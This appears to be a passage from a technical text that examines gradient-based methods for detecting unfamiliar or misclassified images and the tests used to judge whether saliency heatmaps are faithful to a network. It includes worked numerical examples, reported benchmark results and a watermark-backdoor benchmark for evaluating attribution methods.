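A classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, so a network trained only on birds will call a fox a bird, sometimes with high confidence. The fox is an out-of-distribution input, a kind of input absent from the training data. Training has already fitted the weights to familiar images, so another familiar image should require little further change. The weight gradient measures the change an image would require, and it can be computed without updating the weights.

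*Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros learns to draw curves. Given a 5, it rebuilds the curved strokes at the top and bottom but not the straight ones in the middle. The usual measure of abnormality is the reconstruction error, a single number for how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. The weight gradient of that error has a value for every weight, so it also shows in which direction the network would have to change to draw the missing strokes.

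### The Fisher score and the Fisher kernel

The theory behind this comes from statistics. Suppose a model with parameters θ gives every input x a probability P(x). The Fisher score of x is the gradient

U(x) = ∇ ln P(x), taken with respect to θ.

The Fisher score describes how the parameters would have to move to make x more probable. To apply it to an autoencoder, one treats the decoder's output as the mean of a Gaussian distribution over possible images. Minimising the squared reconstruction error is then the same as maximising ln P(x), so the gradient of the error with respect to the weights is the negative Fisher score, up to a constant factor.

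The Fisher kernel compares the scores of two inputs after correcting for the different scales of the parameters:

K(x₁, x₂) = U(x₁)ᵀ F⁻¹ U(x₂),

where F is the average of U Uᵀ over all inputs. Take a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, whose mean is the only parameter. The score of x is x/4, and F is 1/4. For the inputs 2 and 6, the kernel is 0.5 × 4 × 1.5 = 3. For 2 and −6 it is −3, because these two inputs pull the mean in opposite directions.

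Kwon and colleagues argue that the kernel between training images and test images should be larger when the test images are abnormal than when they are normal. But the kernel is large when two inputs produce similar weight gradients, while their method treats dissimilar gradients as the sign of an anomaly. The theory is therefore a reason to look at weight gradients, but it doesn't justify their score.

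### Training an autoencoder to align its gradients

The method is called GradCon, short for "gradient constraint". It trains the autoencoder so that normal images produce gradients that point the same way. At each training step, the program computes the weight gradient of the reconstruction error in every decoder layer and compares it with the average gradient from all earlier steps. With g(i) for the current gradient in layer i and m(i) for the average, the gradient term is

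G = −(average over layers of cos(g(i), m(i))).

G is −1 when the gradients align perfectly and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus 0.03 × G. After training, the anomaly score of a new image is the reconstruction error plus 0.12 × G. Kwon and colleagues raised the weight because G often detected anomalies better than the reconstruction error did.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a gradient, so G measures whether an image would change the weights in an unusual direction. The size of that change affects the score only through the reconstruction error.

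In the main test, the team trained the autoencoder on one class of CIFAR-10, such as cars, and then used it to separate new pictures of cars from an equal number of pictures from the other nine classes. They repeated this for each class and reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal image higher than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

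| Autoencoder | Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reconstruction error | 0.564 |
| With the gradient constraint | Reconstruction error | 0.554 |
| With the gradient constraint | Gradient term | 0.661 |
| With the gradient constraint | Both (GradCon) | 0.664 |

Much of the gain came from cars, where the AUROC rose from 0.353 to 0.619, and trucks, where it rose from 0.390 to 0.709. A value below 0.5 means the plain autoencoder tended to reconstruct other classes better than the one it had trained on. For birds, cats and dogs, the gradient term did slightly worse than the plain reconstruction error.

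GradCon had the highest average AUROC of the ten methods in the 2020 comparison, at 0.664, just ahead of a method based on adversarial networks at 0.657. A detector with that score ranks a random anomalous image above a random normal one only about two times in three, which is too unreliable for most uses. On handwritten digits, GradCon reached 0.973, and the two best other methods reached 0.975. Its practical advantage was its small size, with about 231,000 parameters compared with 6 to 14 million for three of the other methods.

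The gradient term was more useful for detecting bad viewing conditions. Kwon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on clear pictures of traffic signs and tested it on the same signs in rain, snow, haze and other conditions. The gradient term's AUROC exceeded that of the reconstruction error by 0.089 for snow and by 0.612 for rain. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the reconstruction error must have had an AUROC below 0.4 for rain, which means it usually rated a rainy picture as more normal than a clear one.

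### A label for images that have none

An autoencoder compares its output with the input, but a classifier needs a label to compute a loss, and nobody knows the label of a new image. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, used a label that no training image had. Their confounding label marks several classes at once, or none, and in the experiments it marks all of them. The loss is binary cross-entropy, with its separate yes-or-no question for each class. With N classes, all marked "yes", it is

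L = −(1/N) × Σ ln σ(y(c)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Lee and AlRegib reason that although this label is new for every image, a familiar image only requires the network to connect existing features to it. An unfamiliar image also requires new features, so the total change should be larger. They compute the squared length of the gradient separately for each set of weights or biases in the network. A small second network, the detector, takes these numbers and learns to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

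Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*. They defined a network's purview as the extra capacity it would need to represent inputs that differ from its training data. In principle, this is everything the architecture could represent minus what the network has learned. To illustrate the definition, they compared networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gap in gradient size between familiar and unfamiliar images was widest for the digit network and shrank as the training images became more varied.

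The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18. The Mahalanobis method, a strong competitor, measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, purview |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | ImageNet | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.969 |
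| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.895 | 0.858 |

Across two architectures and twelve pairs of image collections, the purview method had the best AUROC in 17 of 24 cases. It did worst when the unfamiliar images resembled the training images, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is also when a person would most need help.

These high scores depend on training the detector with gradients from both familiar and unfamiliar images, with the unfamiliar ones drawn from the same collection as the test images. In practice, nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar images a network will meet. Lee and colleagues did test detectors on adversarial examples made by attacks not used in training. A detector for ResNet-18 trained on one attack still scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on five others. On a sixth, the semantic attack, it scored only 0.605, compared with 0.902 for a detector trained on that attack.

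The confounding label, which is new to the network, seems to matter less than the reasoning behind it suggests. When Lee and colleagues instead used a label marking only the network's top prediction, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against ImageNet fell from 0.969 to 0.951, and the result against house numbers hardly changed.

### What a last-layer gradient contains

Several other methods use only the gradient of the last layer. For an ordinary label, as described earlier, each entry of this gradient is the error at the output times the strength of a feature. The same holds for any target q, a list of values for the classes that sums to one. The cross-entropy loss is then

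L = −Σ q(c) ln p(c) = −Σ q(c) y(c) + ln Σ exp(y(j)),

and its derivative with respect to w(c,k), the weight that connects feature z(k) to class c, is

∂L/∂w(c,k) = (p(c) − q(c)) × z(k).

For the spoonbill photograph, z is (2, 1, 1) for body, legs and bill. With flamingo as the target, the gradient is:

| Class | Error p − q | Body | Legs | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill | 0.705 | 1.410 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
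| Flamingo | −0.740 | −1.480 | −0.740 | −0.740 |
| Crane | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Each row of the gradient is the same list of features multiplied by that class's error. The gradient's size, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its nine entries, is therefore the total absolute error, 1.48, times the total feature strength, 4, which is 5.92.

Anyone who has the probabilities and the features can fill in this table without backpropagation. For a network with 1,000 classes and 2,048 final features, the gradient has about two million entries, but 3,048 numbers determine all of them. The same holds for any other loss computed from the logits, though the formula for the error differs. A last-layer gradient may still be a convenient way to combine outputs and features, but it adds no information about the image.

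### Introspective learning

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Introspective Learning*, use last-layer gradients to make a second prediction. After the classifier predicts class P, their method treats each class in turn as the label and computes the gradient of the loss. They interpret these gradients as the network's answers to "Why P, rather than Q?" for every class Q. The same loss produces the contrastive heatmaps described earlier. A small three-layer network then takes the gradients as input and predicts the class again. It trains on the original training images while the classifier stays fixed.

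Backpropagating once with a label that marks every class avoids a separate backward pass for each class. With cross-entropy, the loss for this label is the sum of the losses for the single labels, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. In row c of the summed gradient, the error is N × p(c) − 1, where N is the number of classes and p(c) is the predicted probability of class c. This error is about 1.1 for spoonbill, −0.2 for flamingo and −0.9 for crane.

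Prabhushankar and AlRegib claim that the gradients for different classes are orthogonal (perpendicular) in a well-trained network. They use this to explain why the second prediction should resist noise: a disturbance would have to upset N separate relationships instead of one. The exact formula doesn't support the claim. The errors are (0.705, −0.740, 0.035) with flamingo as the label and (0.705, 0.260, −0.965) with crane. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.22, but it would be 0 if they were orthogonal. As more training makes the network certain of the spoonbill, the errors approach (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), and the cosine rises toward 0.5. The two gradients share the row of the predicted class, so they can't be perpendicular.

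The proof fails partly because it replaces exp(y) with 1 + y + y²/2 while assuming that the predicted class has a large logit. At y = 10 the approximation gives 61, but the true value is about 22,000. A weaker claim is correct, that only the rows for P and Q differ much from zero in a confident network, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib's pictures of a digit classifier's gradients show this pattern. Later in the argument, they keep only row Q from each gradient. These rows can't overlap because they are in different places in the table, but each is still a multiple of the same features.

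The method improved accuracy on distorted images. The first column of the table shows the ResNet-18 classifier alone. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur and snow.

| Test images | Classifier alone | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.02% | 90.93% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 67.89% | 71.4% |

Adding the second stage to a network trained with AugMix, which already makes classifiers more robust to distortion, raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 89.85 to 89.89 per cent. However, the second stage reduced the network's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, by 43 per cent.

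To detect out-of-distribution inputs, Prabhushankar and AlRegib used the largest class probability as the score, where a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Taking this probability from the second stage raised the AUROC from 0.886 to 0.978 on texture images and from 0.894 to 0.912 on house numbers, but lowered it from 0.961 to 0.957 on LSUN, a collection of scenes. With ODIN, a score that rescales the logits first, the AUROC on LSUN fell more, from 0.987 to 0.959.

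The second stage receives only a rearrangement of the classifier's outputs and features, so the improvement must come from how it processes them. The second stage may just be a better final classifier than a single linear layer. Giving the same small network the features and probabilities directly would show whether the gradients contribute anything.

### Why familiar images can have larger gradients

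Lee and colleagues found larger gradients for unfamiliar images. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) found the opposite in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* and based a detector called GradNorm on it. GradNorm uses a uniform target, which assigns each of the N classes a probability of 1/N. It adds up the absolute values of the last-layer gradient and treats a high total as a sign that the image is familiar.

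The factorisation shows how the target can reverse the result. Suppose a photograph of a fox activates the same features as the spoonbill, but half as strongly, so z is (1, 0.5, 0.5). The logits also halve, and the probabilities become 0.547, 0.332 and 0.122.

| Target | Photograph | Total error | Feature strength | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Spoonbill | 0.744 | 4 | 2.98 |
| Uniform | Fox | 0.426 | 2 | 0.85 |
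| Predicted class | Spoonbill | 0.589 | 4 | 2.36 |
| Predicted class | Fox | 0.907 | 2 | 1.81 |

With the uniform target, the error grows with the network's confidence. The familiar photograph has both the larger error and the stronger features, and both increase its gradient. With the predicted class as the target, the error shrinks as confidence grows, so the familiar photograph has the smaller error but still has the stronger features. In this example the features have the larger effect, and the spoonbill still has the larger gradient. In Huang and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet, the error usually had the larger effect, so familiar images had smaller gradients, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Their two measurements differed only in the target, so the size of a gradient has no fixed relation to familiarity.

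With Lee and AlRegib's all-classes label and binary cross-entropy, the error for class c is (σ(y(c)) − 1)/N, which depends only on that class's logit and not on how it compares with the others. Before division by N, the absolute errors add up to 0.33 for the spoonbill and 0.68 for the fox, whose logits are all lower. Adding 6 to every logit, as in the earlier example, brings both totals below 0.01 without changing any probability. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee larger gradients for unfamiliar images. The trained detector doesn't need this guarantee, because it learns from examples whether unfamiliar images produce larger or smaller gradients, and it also uses gradients from earlier layers.

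Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, using unfamiliar images from four collections that covered plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. Its average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.827 for the best competing method. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, GradNorm still accepted 54.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 71.0 per cent for the competing method. On a DenseNet, GradNorm's lead in AUROC was much smaller, at 0.881 to 0.873. GradNorm needs no unfamiliar images for training, so these results are more realistic than those of the purview method.

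GradNorm did badly in the 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.594 for a CIFAR-10 ResNet tested on house numbers, and 0.378 for a house-number DenseNet tested on CIFAR-10. The largest class probability alone scored 0.935 and 0.919 on the same two tests. GradNorm multiplies a measure of confidence by the strength of the features. The feature term probably caused the low scores, because ordinary training does not force features to be stronger for familiar images.

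### Detection without gradients

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, drew the general conclusion that such detectors work because of the features and the output probabilities, so the gradient computation is unnecessary. They tested this by removing the feature factor from GradNorm, which leaves only the distance between the probabilities and a uniform distribution:

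Σ |p(c) − 1/N|.

They did the same with ExGrad, their own gradient score. ExGrad computes the gradient's size with each class as the label, then averages these sizes, weighting each by the network's probability for that class. The total error for label c is 2 × (1 − p(c)), so ExGrad in the last layer equals the feature strength times 2 × Σ p(c)(1 − p(c)). When the network is confident, this sum is small but the feature strength tends to be large, so here too the factors can offset each other.

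The table shows the average AUROC over six pairings of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10.

| Score | Gradients from all layers | Gradients from the last layer | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.935 |
| ExGrad | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.933 |

The two scores that use only probabilities did best, but their lead is not decisive, because results varied a good deal from pair to pair, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.09. Still, a score that requires no backward pass only has to do equally well to show that the gradients are not the reason for the performance.

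In tests by Igoe and colleagues, using gradients from all layers to detect unfamiliar images, instead of gradients from the last layer alone, brought small gains at most and sometimes made the score worse. They therefore also question the idea that unfamiliar images need large changes throughout the network. Most of a deep network extracts features, so if that idea were right, the extra layers should have improved detection a lot.

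Their evidence comes from small images and few classes. Igoe and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues, in their own analysis of GradNorm, found that the product of the two factors worked better than either factor alone. Feature strength may therefore help on ImageNet and hurt on smaller collections. If so, it would be a setting to check for each network, but not a reason to use gradients, because measuring feature strength takes no backward pass either.

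### Detecting wrong predictions

A network can also misclassify a picture of a familiar kind. *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) proposed GradTrust to detect such mistakes. GradTrust assigns a target of 1 to the most likely classes other than P (ten in the paper's experiments) and 0 to every other class, including P. It computes the squared difference between the logits and these targets, and backpropagates this loss to the last layer's weights. It then calculates the variance of the gradients in each class's row and divides the largest variance by the average variance for the likely alternatives. A high ratio means the prediction deserves trust.

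The factorisation simplifies this score too, because each row is the features multiplied by the difference between the class's logit and its target. The row's variance is therefore proportional to the square of that difference. The features contribute the same factor to both parts of the ratio, so they cancel and the score depends only on the logits. For the spoonbill photograph, with both rivals as likely alternatives, the differences are 4, 2 and 0. Their squares are 16, 4 and 0, and the score is 16/2 = 8. Adding 6 to every logit changes the differences to 10, 8 and 6 and lowers the score to 100/50 = 2, but leaves the prediction and its probability unchanged. Prabhushankar and AlRegib warn that the score has no upper limit and that its values aren't comparable between networks. The shared shift can also vary from image to image, which is a further reason for caution.

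They tested GradTrust on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with 14 networks. For each method, they sorted the images by score, plotted the network's accuracy at each percentile and measured the area under the curve. The margin score compares the network's top prediction with its second-ranked one.

| Network | Largest probability | Margin | GradTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 72.9 | 79.0 | 92.1 |
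| ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 88.2 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.1 | 85.8 | 90.2 |

GradTrust was far ahead on the older networks, but the margin score beat it on five of the seven most accurate ones. Similarly, among networks that recognise actions in videos, GradTrust led on three convolutional networks and the margin score led on two transformers. The margin is simpler to compute and unaffected by a shared shift, so it is the better default for a modern classifier.

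The comparison also shows that detecting unfamiliar images and detecting mistakes are different tasks. On ResNet-50, GradNorm scored 77.4 and the purview method 71.7, both below the score for the largest probability. Some of the apparent mistakes came from the dataset rather than the network. Prabhushankar and AlRegib found that the images with high confidence but low GradTrust included wrong labels, pictures with two correct answers, such as a horn on a stage, and pairs of classes that even people can hardly tell apart, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

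### What earlier layers may add

The factorisation limits only the last layer's gradient. The weight gradient in an earlier layer combines the activations entering that layer with an error signal passed back through all later layers. The final features and probabilities don't determine these quantities, so earlier gradients could contain additional evidence.

Huang and colleagues measured how much GradNorm benefits from each part of the ResNet:

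| Gradients from | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the image) | 0.764 |
| Block 2 | 0.766 |
| Block 3 | 0.781 |
| Block 4 | 0.851 |
| Last layer | 0.863 |
| All layers together | 0.811 |

Combining all the layers did worse than using the last one alone, but the earlier layers may still be informative. GradNorm adds the gradients from all the layers into one total, so a layer with many weights or large gradients can dominate the score even if it is little help in telling whether the image is familiar.

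Methods that keep the layers separate have had more success. GradCon computes one cosine per layer and gives each the same weight. In the traffic-sign tests, averaging all four decoder layers gave an AUROC of 0.891 for badly exposed pictures, compared with 0.859 for the best single layer. For snow the gain was smaller, from 0.693 to 0.702. The purview method instead trains its detector to weight the layers, which requires examples of unfamiliar images. A fair test of the gradients would compare this detector with an identical one that uses the strength of the activations in each layer, since activations also come from the whole network and require no backward pass.

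A score computed from the probabilities is therefore a sensible starting point for flagging unfamiliar images, because it takes almost no computation. Weight gradients from earlier layers are worth adding only if they improve detection of a kind of unfamiliar image that the detector was not trained or tuned on.

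## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the network

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computes. Researchers can rarely check a heatmap against a known answer, because nobody has a list of the pixels that the network used. They instead test for results they would expect if the explanation were faithful. The easiest tests can only rule a method out, so it makes sense to run them first.

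### Randomising the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change any heatmap that explains the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) turned this into a test with three versions. The first randomises all the weights at once, the second starts at the last layer and randomises one more layer at each step, and the third randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained. A companion test involves training the same network on shuffled labels and checking that its heatmaps differ from the original ones.

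In the running example, suppose randomisation changes the spoonbill's weights for body, legs and bill to −0.5, 1 and 0.2. The Grad-CAM map changes from 6, 4, 0 and 6 to 0.8, 0, 0 and 2, so the method passes the test. But the bottom left cell stays at 0, because the random weights multiply activation maps from layers that are still trained. This similarity disappears only when the randomisation reaches the earlier layers.

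The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM among the methods that fail the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes this result because the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a heatmap may stay on the object whatever the network's weights are. The 2021 paper therefore used pictures that contained both a shape and a digit. It compared heatmaps from a network trained to name the shape and another trained to name the digit with those from a random network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this modified test by highlighting the object that determined the label. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A separate reason to prefer the plain gradient is that, whatever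 images are used, guided backpropagation gives credit to x in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where x has no effect.

The result also depends on how the heatmaps are compared. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a transformer layer by layer and found more similarity with Pearson correlation, which compares the values, than with rank correlation, which compares only their order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) ran a version of the test on nine methods, mostly with 100 images. Average rank correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.19, with 0.075 for the plain gradient and 0.016 for Integrated Gradients. Positive and negative correlations can cancel out to give an average near zero, so it is safer to average the absolute values, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* did.

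Passing the test shows that the heatmap depends on the weights, but it may not depend on them in the right way. For example, a program that generated a random heatmap using the weights as the seed would also pass.

A method that is sensitive to the weights can give different explanations for networks that all perform well. *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation on heart recordings, compared networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. All of them performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. Each map could still be right about its own network. Suppose two features, a and b, always have the same value, and one network computes 2a + b while another computes a + 2b. Their outputs agree on every image, but a faithful ranking puts a first for one network and b first for the other. A ranking shared by both networks must be wrong about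 one of them or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this conflict for features that rise and fall together.

### Shifting the input by a constant

The next test changes how the pixels are stored without changing what the network does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a fixed image m to every input and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate:

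w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b.

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* takes a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.3 per cent accuracy, shifts the pixel range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. All activations, predictions and gradients stay the same, so the heatmap should too. The table shows the calculation for a single pixel with a weight of 2.

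| | Original | Shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bias | 0 | 2 |
| Output | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The shift changes the stored value of black from 0 to −1, so the black baseline moves with the image while the zero baseline stays the same. In the experiment, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, gradient times input failed, and Integrated Gradients passed only with the black baseline. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

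Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard instead of a uniform shade. Every baseline they tried for Integrated Gradients now failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. They could also plant a picture of their own in an explanation by choosing the shift, and they did so with a hand-drawn cat.

The failures of Integrated Gradients come from how the user defines the baseline. If the user also adds the shift m to the baseline, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, and the method passes for any shift. So the baseline should represent the same picture before and after preprocessing, even if its pixel values change. This matters because software often rescales pixels before they reach the network, and zero may then stand for grey.

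Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since guided backpropagation passes it too. Grad-CAM passes automatically because it uses the last activation maps, which the shift leaves unchanged. It would fail a similar test in which an engineer added a constant to those maps and compensated for it in the final layer.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A method that passes both tests may still highlight the wrong regions. To make a deletion curve, a program removes pixels from hottest to coolest and records the probability of P after each step. For an insertion curve, it starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. A good heatmap should give a low average probability on the deletion curve and a high one on the insertion curve.

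The four cells of the running example can stand in for pixels, and setting a cell's activations to zero removes it. With all four cells present, the spoonbill's probability is 0.705. The weighted contrast ranks the cells in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. In the logit map, the top left cell (bill) ties with the bottom right cell (body and legs), so the table gives both possible orders.

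| Order of removal | After 1 cell | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion average | Insertion average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted contrast | 0.348 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.732 |
| Logit map, bill first | 0.348 | 0.422 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.359 | 0.692 |
| Logit map, legs first | 0.766 | 0.422 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.464 | 0.596 |

Removing the cell with the legs raises the spoonbill's probability, because the legs support the flamingo and the crane more than the spoonbill. The logit map nevertheless gives that cell as much heat as the bill. The weighted contrast does better on both curves, but tracking a probability gives it an advantage. If the program tracks the spoonbill's logit instead, the logit map has the better deletion average, 0.875 against 1.375 for the weighted contrast. The user therefore has to decide which output to explain before comparing methods.

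Removing pixels from real photographs causes a second problem, because a program has to replace them with something. A black patch over a spoonbill's bill might look like the black tip of a flamingo's. If the predicted probability of a spoonbill then falls, the heatmap may have correctly marked the pixels the network relied on, or the probability may have fallen because the altered picture is unlike any in the training data.

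Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, review attempts to solve this problem. One test, ROAR, trains a new network on images with the same kind of gaps. This makes the gaps familiar, but the test then measures the new network instead of the one the heatmap explains. Another, ROAD, reduces the unfamiliarity without retraining. The shape of the gap can also reveal the class. If a heatmap traces a spoonbill exactly, deleting the hot pixels leaves a spoonbill-shaped hole.

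### Optimising the curves directly

Møller and colleagues reasoned that if the areas under the curves measure faithfulness, a program should maximise that measure directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels while the classifier stays fixed. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise. Training raises the probability that the classifier gives to its original prediction. Because k varies, the ranking has to work at every point on the curve.

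Selecting the top k pixels has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a pixel's score usually doesn't change which pixels are selected. Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores before sorting them and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off in the backward pass.

Møller and colleagues reverse the deletion curve, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and recording how much the output changes. If missing pixels were filled in the same way for both curves, the insertion area would equal one minus the deletion area, and the second curve would add no information. They therefore use blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. The final score is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

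The ranking network was trained on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested on 1,000 others, with three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer. In the table, RISE is the random-masking method from Xie and colleagues' user study.

| Method | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 |
| Plain gradient | 0.294 |

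Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where it scored 0.139 less than RISE. The size of its lead also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.199 with zeros and by 0.063 with blur.

A method trained on a measure should do well on it, so these scores don't show that Ra-NEM's maps reflect the classifier's reasoning better than the others do. Ra-NEM also passed the weight-randomisation test, with an average correlation of 0.051. This is limited evidence of faithfulness, because the ranking network reads the classifier's internal features, which random weights disrupt whether or not the ranking was faithful. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-NEM can highlight the wrong area, since it predicts a ranking for a new image without trying any deletions on it.

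Møller and colleagues show that every test of this kind assumes the best set of k pixels is always contained in the best set of k + 1. Otherwise, no single ranking can be best at every size. The assumption fails if, for example, a bird's bill is the best single region but its neck and legs together are the best pair. They consider the assumption unrealistic for many networks, and point out that anyone who shows importance as a single heatmap already relies on it.

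### Networks with a planted answer

An experimenter can know which feature a network uses by training it to use that feature. Yang and colleagues did this by planting a backdoor. They added a faint watermark to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The trained network classified clean images normally but assigned the chosen class to up to 100 per cent of watermarked images.

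The test then has four steps:

1. Take a clean picture and add the watermark, so that the network predicts the chosen class.
2. Make a heatmap for that class.
3. Replace the hottest pixels with the same pixels from the clean picture.
4. Check whether the prediction returns to the original class.

A second measure, trigger recall, is the share of the watermark's pixels that are among the hottest in the heatmap. The repaired picture lies between two pictures that the network handles well, so it is less unfamiliar to the network than one with black patches. Yang and colleagues concede that it is still somewhat unfamiliar.

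The benchmark compared nine methods on ResNet-18 networks, using ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs. Gradient methods such as SmoothGrad did best on CIFAR-10. Methods related to Integrated Gradients did best on traffic signs, and their results varied least between datasets. Grad-CAM and the related FullGrad generally did worse on the visible watermark. Their coarse grids can't trace a fine pattern, so the benchmark partly measures resolution.

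The best output to differentiate depended on the method. Grad-CAM and FullGrad tended to do better with the probability, whereas Integrated Gradients and related methods did better with the logit. Results for gradient methods varied, but using the logit helped them locate the watermark. The Grad-CAM result fits the earlier analysis, because the gradient of a probability removes features that the rival classes share. The Integrated Gradients result conflicts with Lerma and Lucas's advice to use probabilities for such methods.

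The difference between logits and probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew. This is more likely because the probability outside the top class is spread over many improbable classes, as in the second blurring test by Eriksson and colleagues. Yang and colleagues instead say that softmax spreads probability more evenly over more classes, but a confident network's probabilities are far from even however many classes it has.

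Wang and Wang's weighted contrast roughly matched the best setting for FullGrad and the integration methods, but not for Grad-CAM or the gradient methods.

Yang and colleagues rated existing tests on whether they leave the network unchanged, keep the inputs familiar to the network, have a known answer and detect small differences between heatmaps. They gave their own benchmark 3.5 points out of 4 and no other test more than 3. Weight randomisation loses points for changing the network, although that is the test's purpose. The ratings don't capture one limitation of the backdoor benchmark. A watermark is one small feature that determines the prediction by itself, so finding it doesn't show that a method can divide credit among the many overlapping features of a real bird.

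Some researchers instead call an explanation wrong if it highlights anything with no statistical link to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and even counterfactuals fail this test because of suppressor variables. Suppose the brightness of a bird's bill is s + l, where s depends on the species and l on the lighting, and the brightness of a background pixel is just l. A network can subtract the second value from the first to recover s. The background pixel is a suppressor variable, since it has no association with the species but the network needs it and gives it a weight of −1. The test suits a user who wants to learn how the species differ, because the pixel is irrelevant to that, but it would wrongly fail a method that correctly shows the network using the pixel.

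### Testing a contrast between P and Q

None of these tests measures whether a contrastive map has found what separates P from Q. Suppose masking a region lowers P's probability from 0.5 to 0.3 and Q's from 0.4 to 0.2. A deletion curve for P would count the drop of 0.2 as a success, although the region supported both classes equally. The test has to track P and Q together, and Zhang and colleagues do so with the relative confidence drop:

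RD = [p(P) − p*(P)] − [p(Q) − p*(Q)],

where p* is the probability after masking. In this example it is 0. The table gives the results of removing one cell at a time from the spoonbill photograph, with the flamingo as Q.

| Cell removed | Fall in spoonbill's probability | Fall in flamingo's probability | Relative confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (bill) | 0.36 | −0.31 | 0.67 |
| Top right (body) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
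| Bottom left (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (body and legs) | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.15 |

Only the bill gives a large positive value. The legs give a negative value, which also confirms that they are evidence for the flamingo.

The differences between real methods can be small, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Birds-525. After they masked the hottest 10 per cent of pixels, the relative drop was 0.245 for Grad-CAM and 0.260 for Grad-CAM with their subtraction of similar classes. The same subtraction raised the drop from 0.255 to 0.270 for LayerCAM and from 0.217 to 0.227 for Score-CAM, which weights activation maps without gradients. The gain was largest when the comparison strength, which sets how much is subtracted, was about 0.8, and it fell slightly at higher values.

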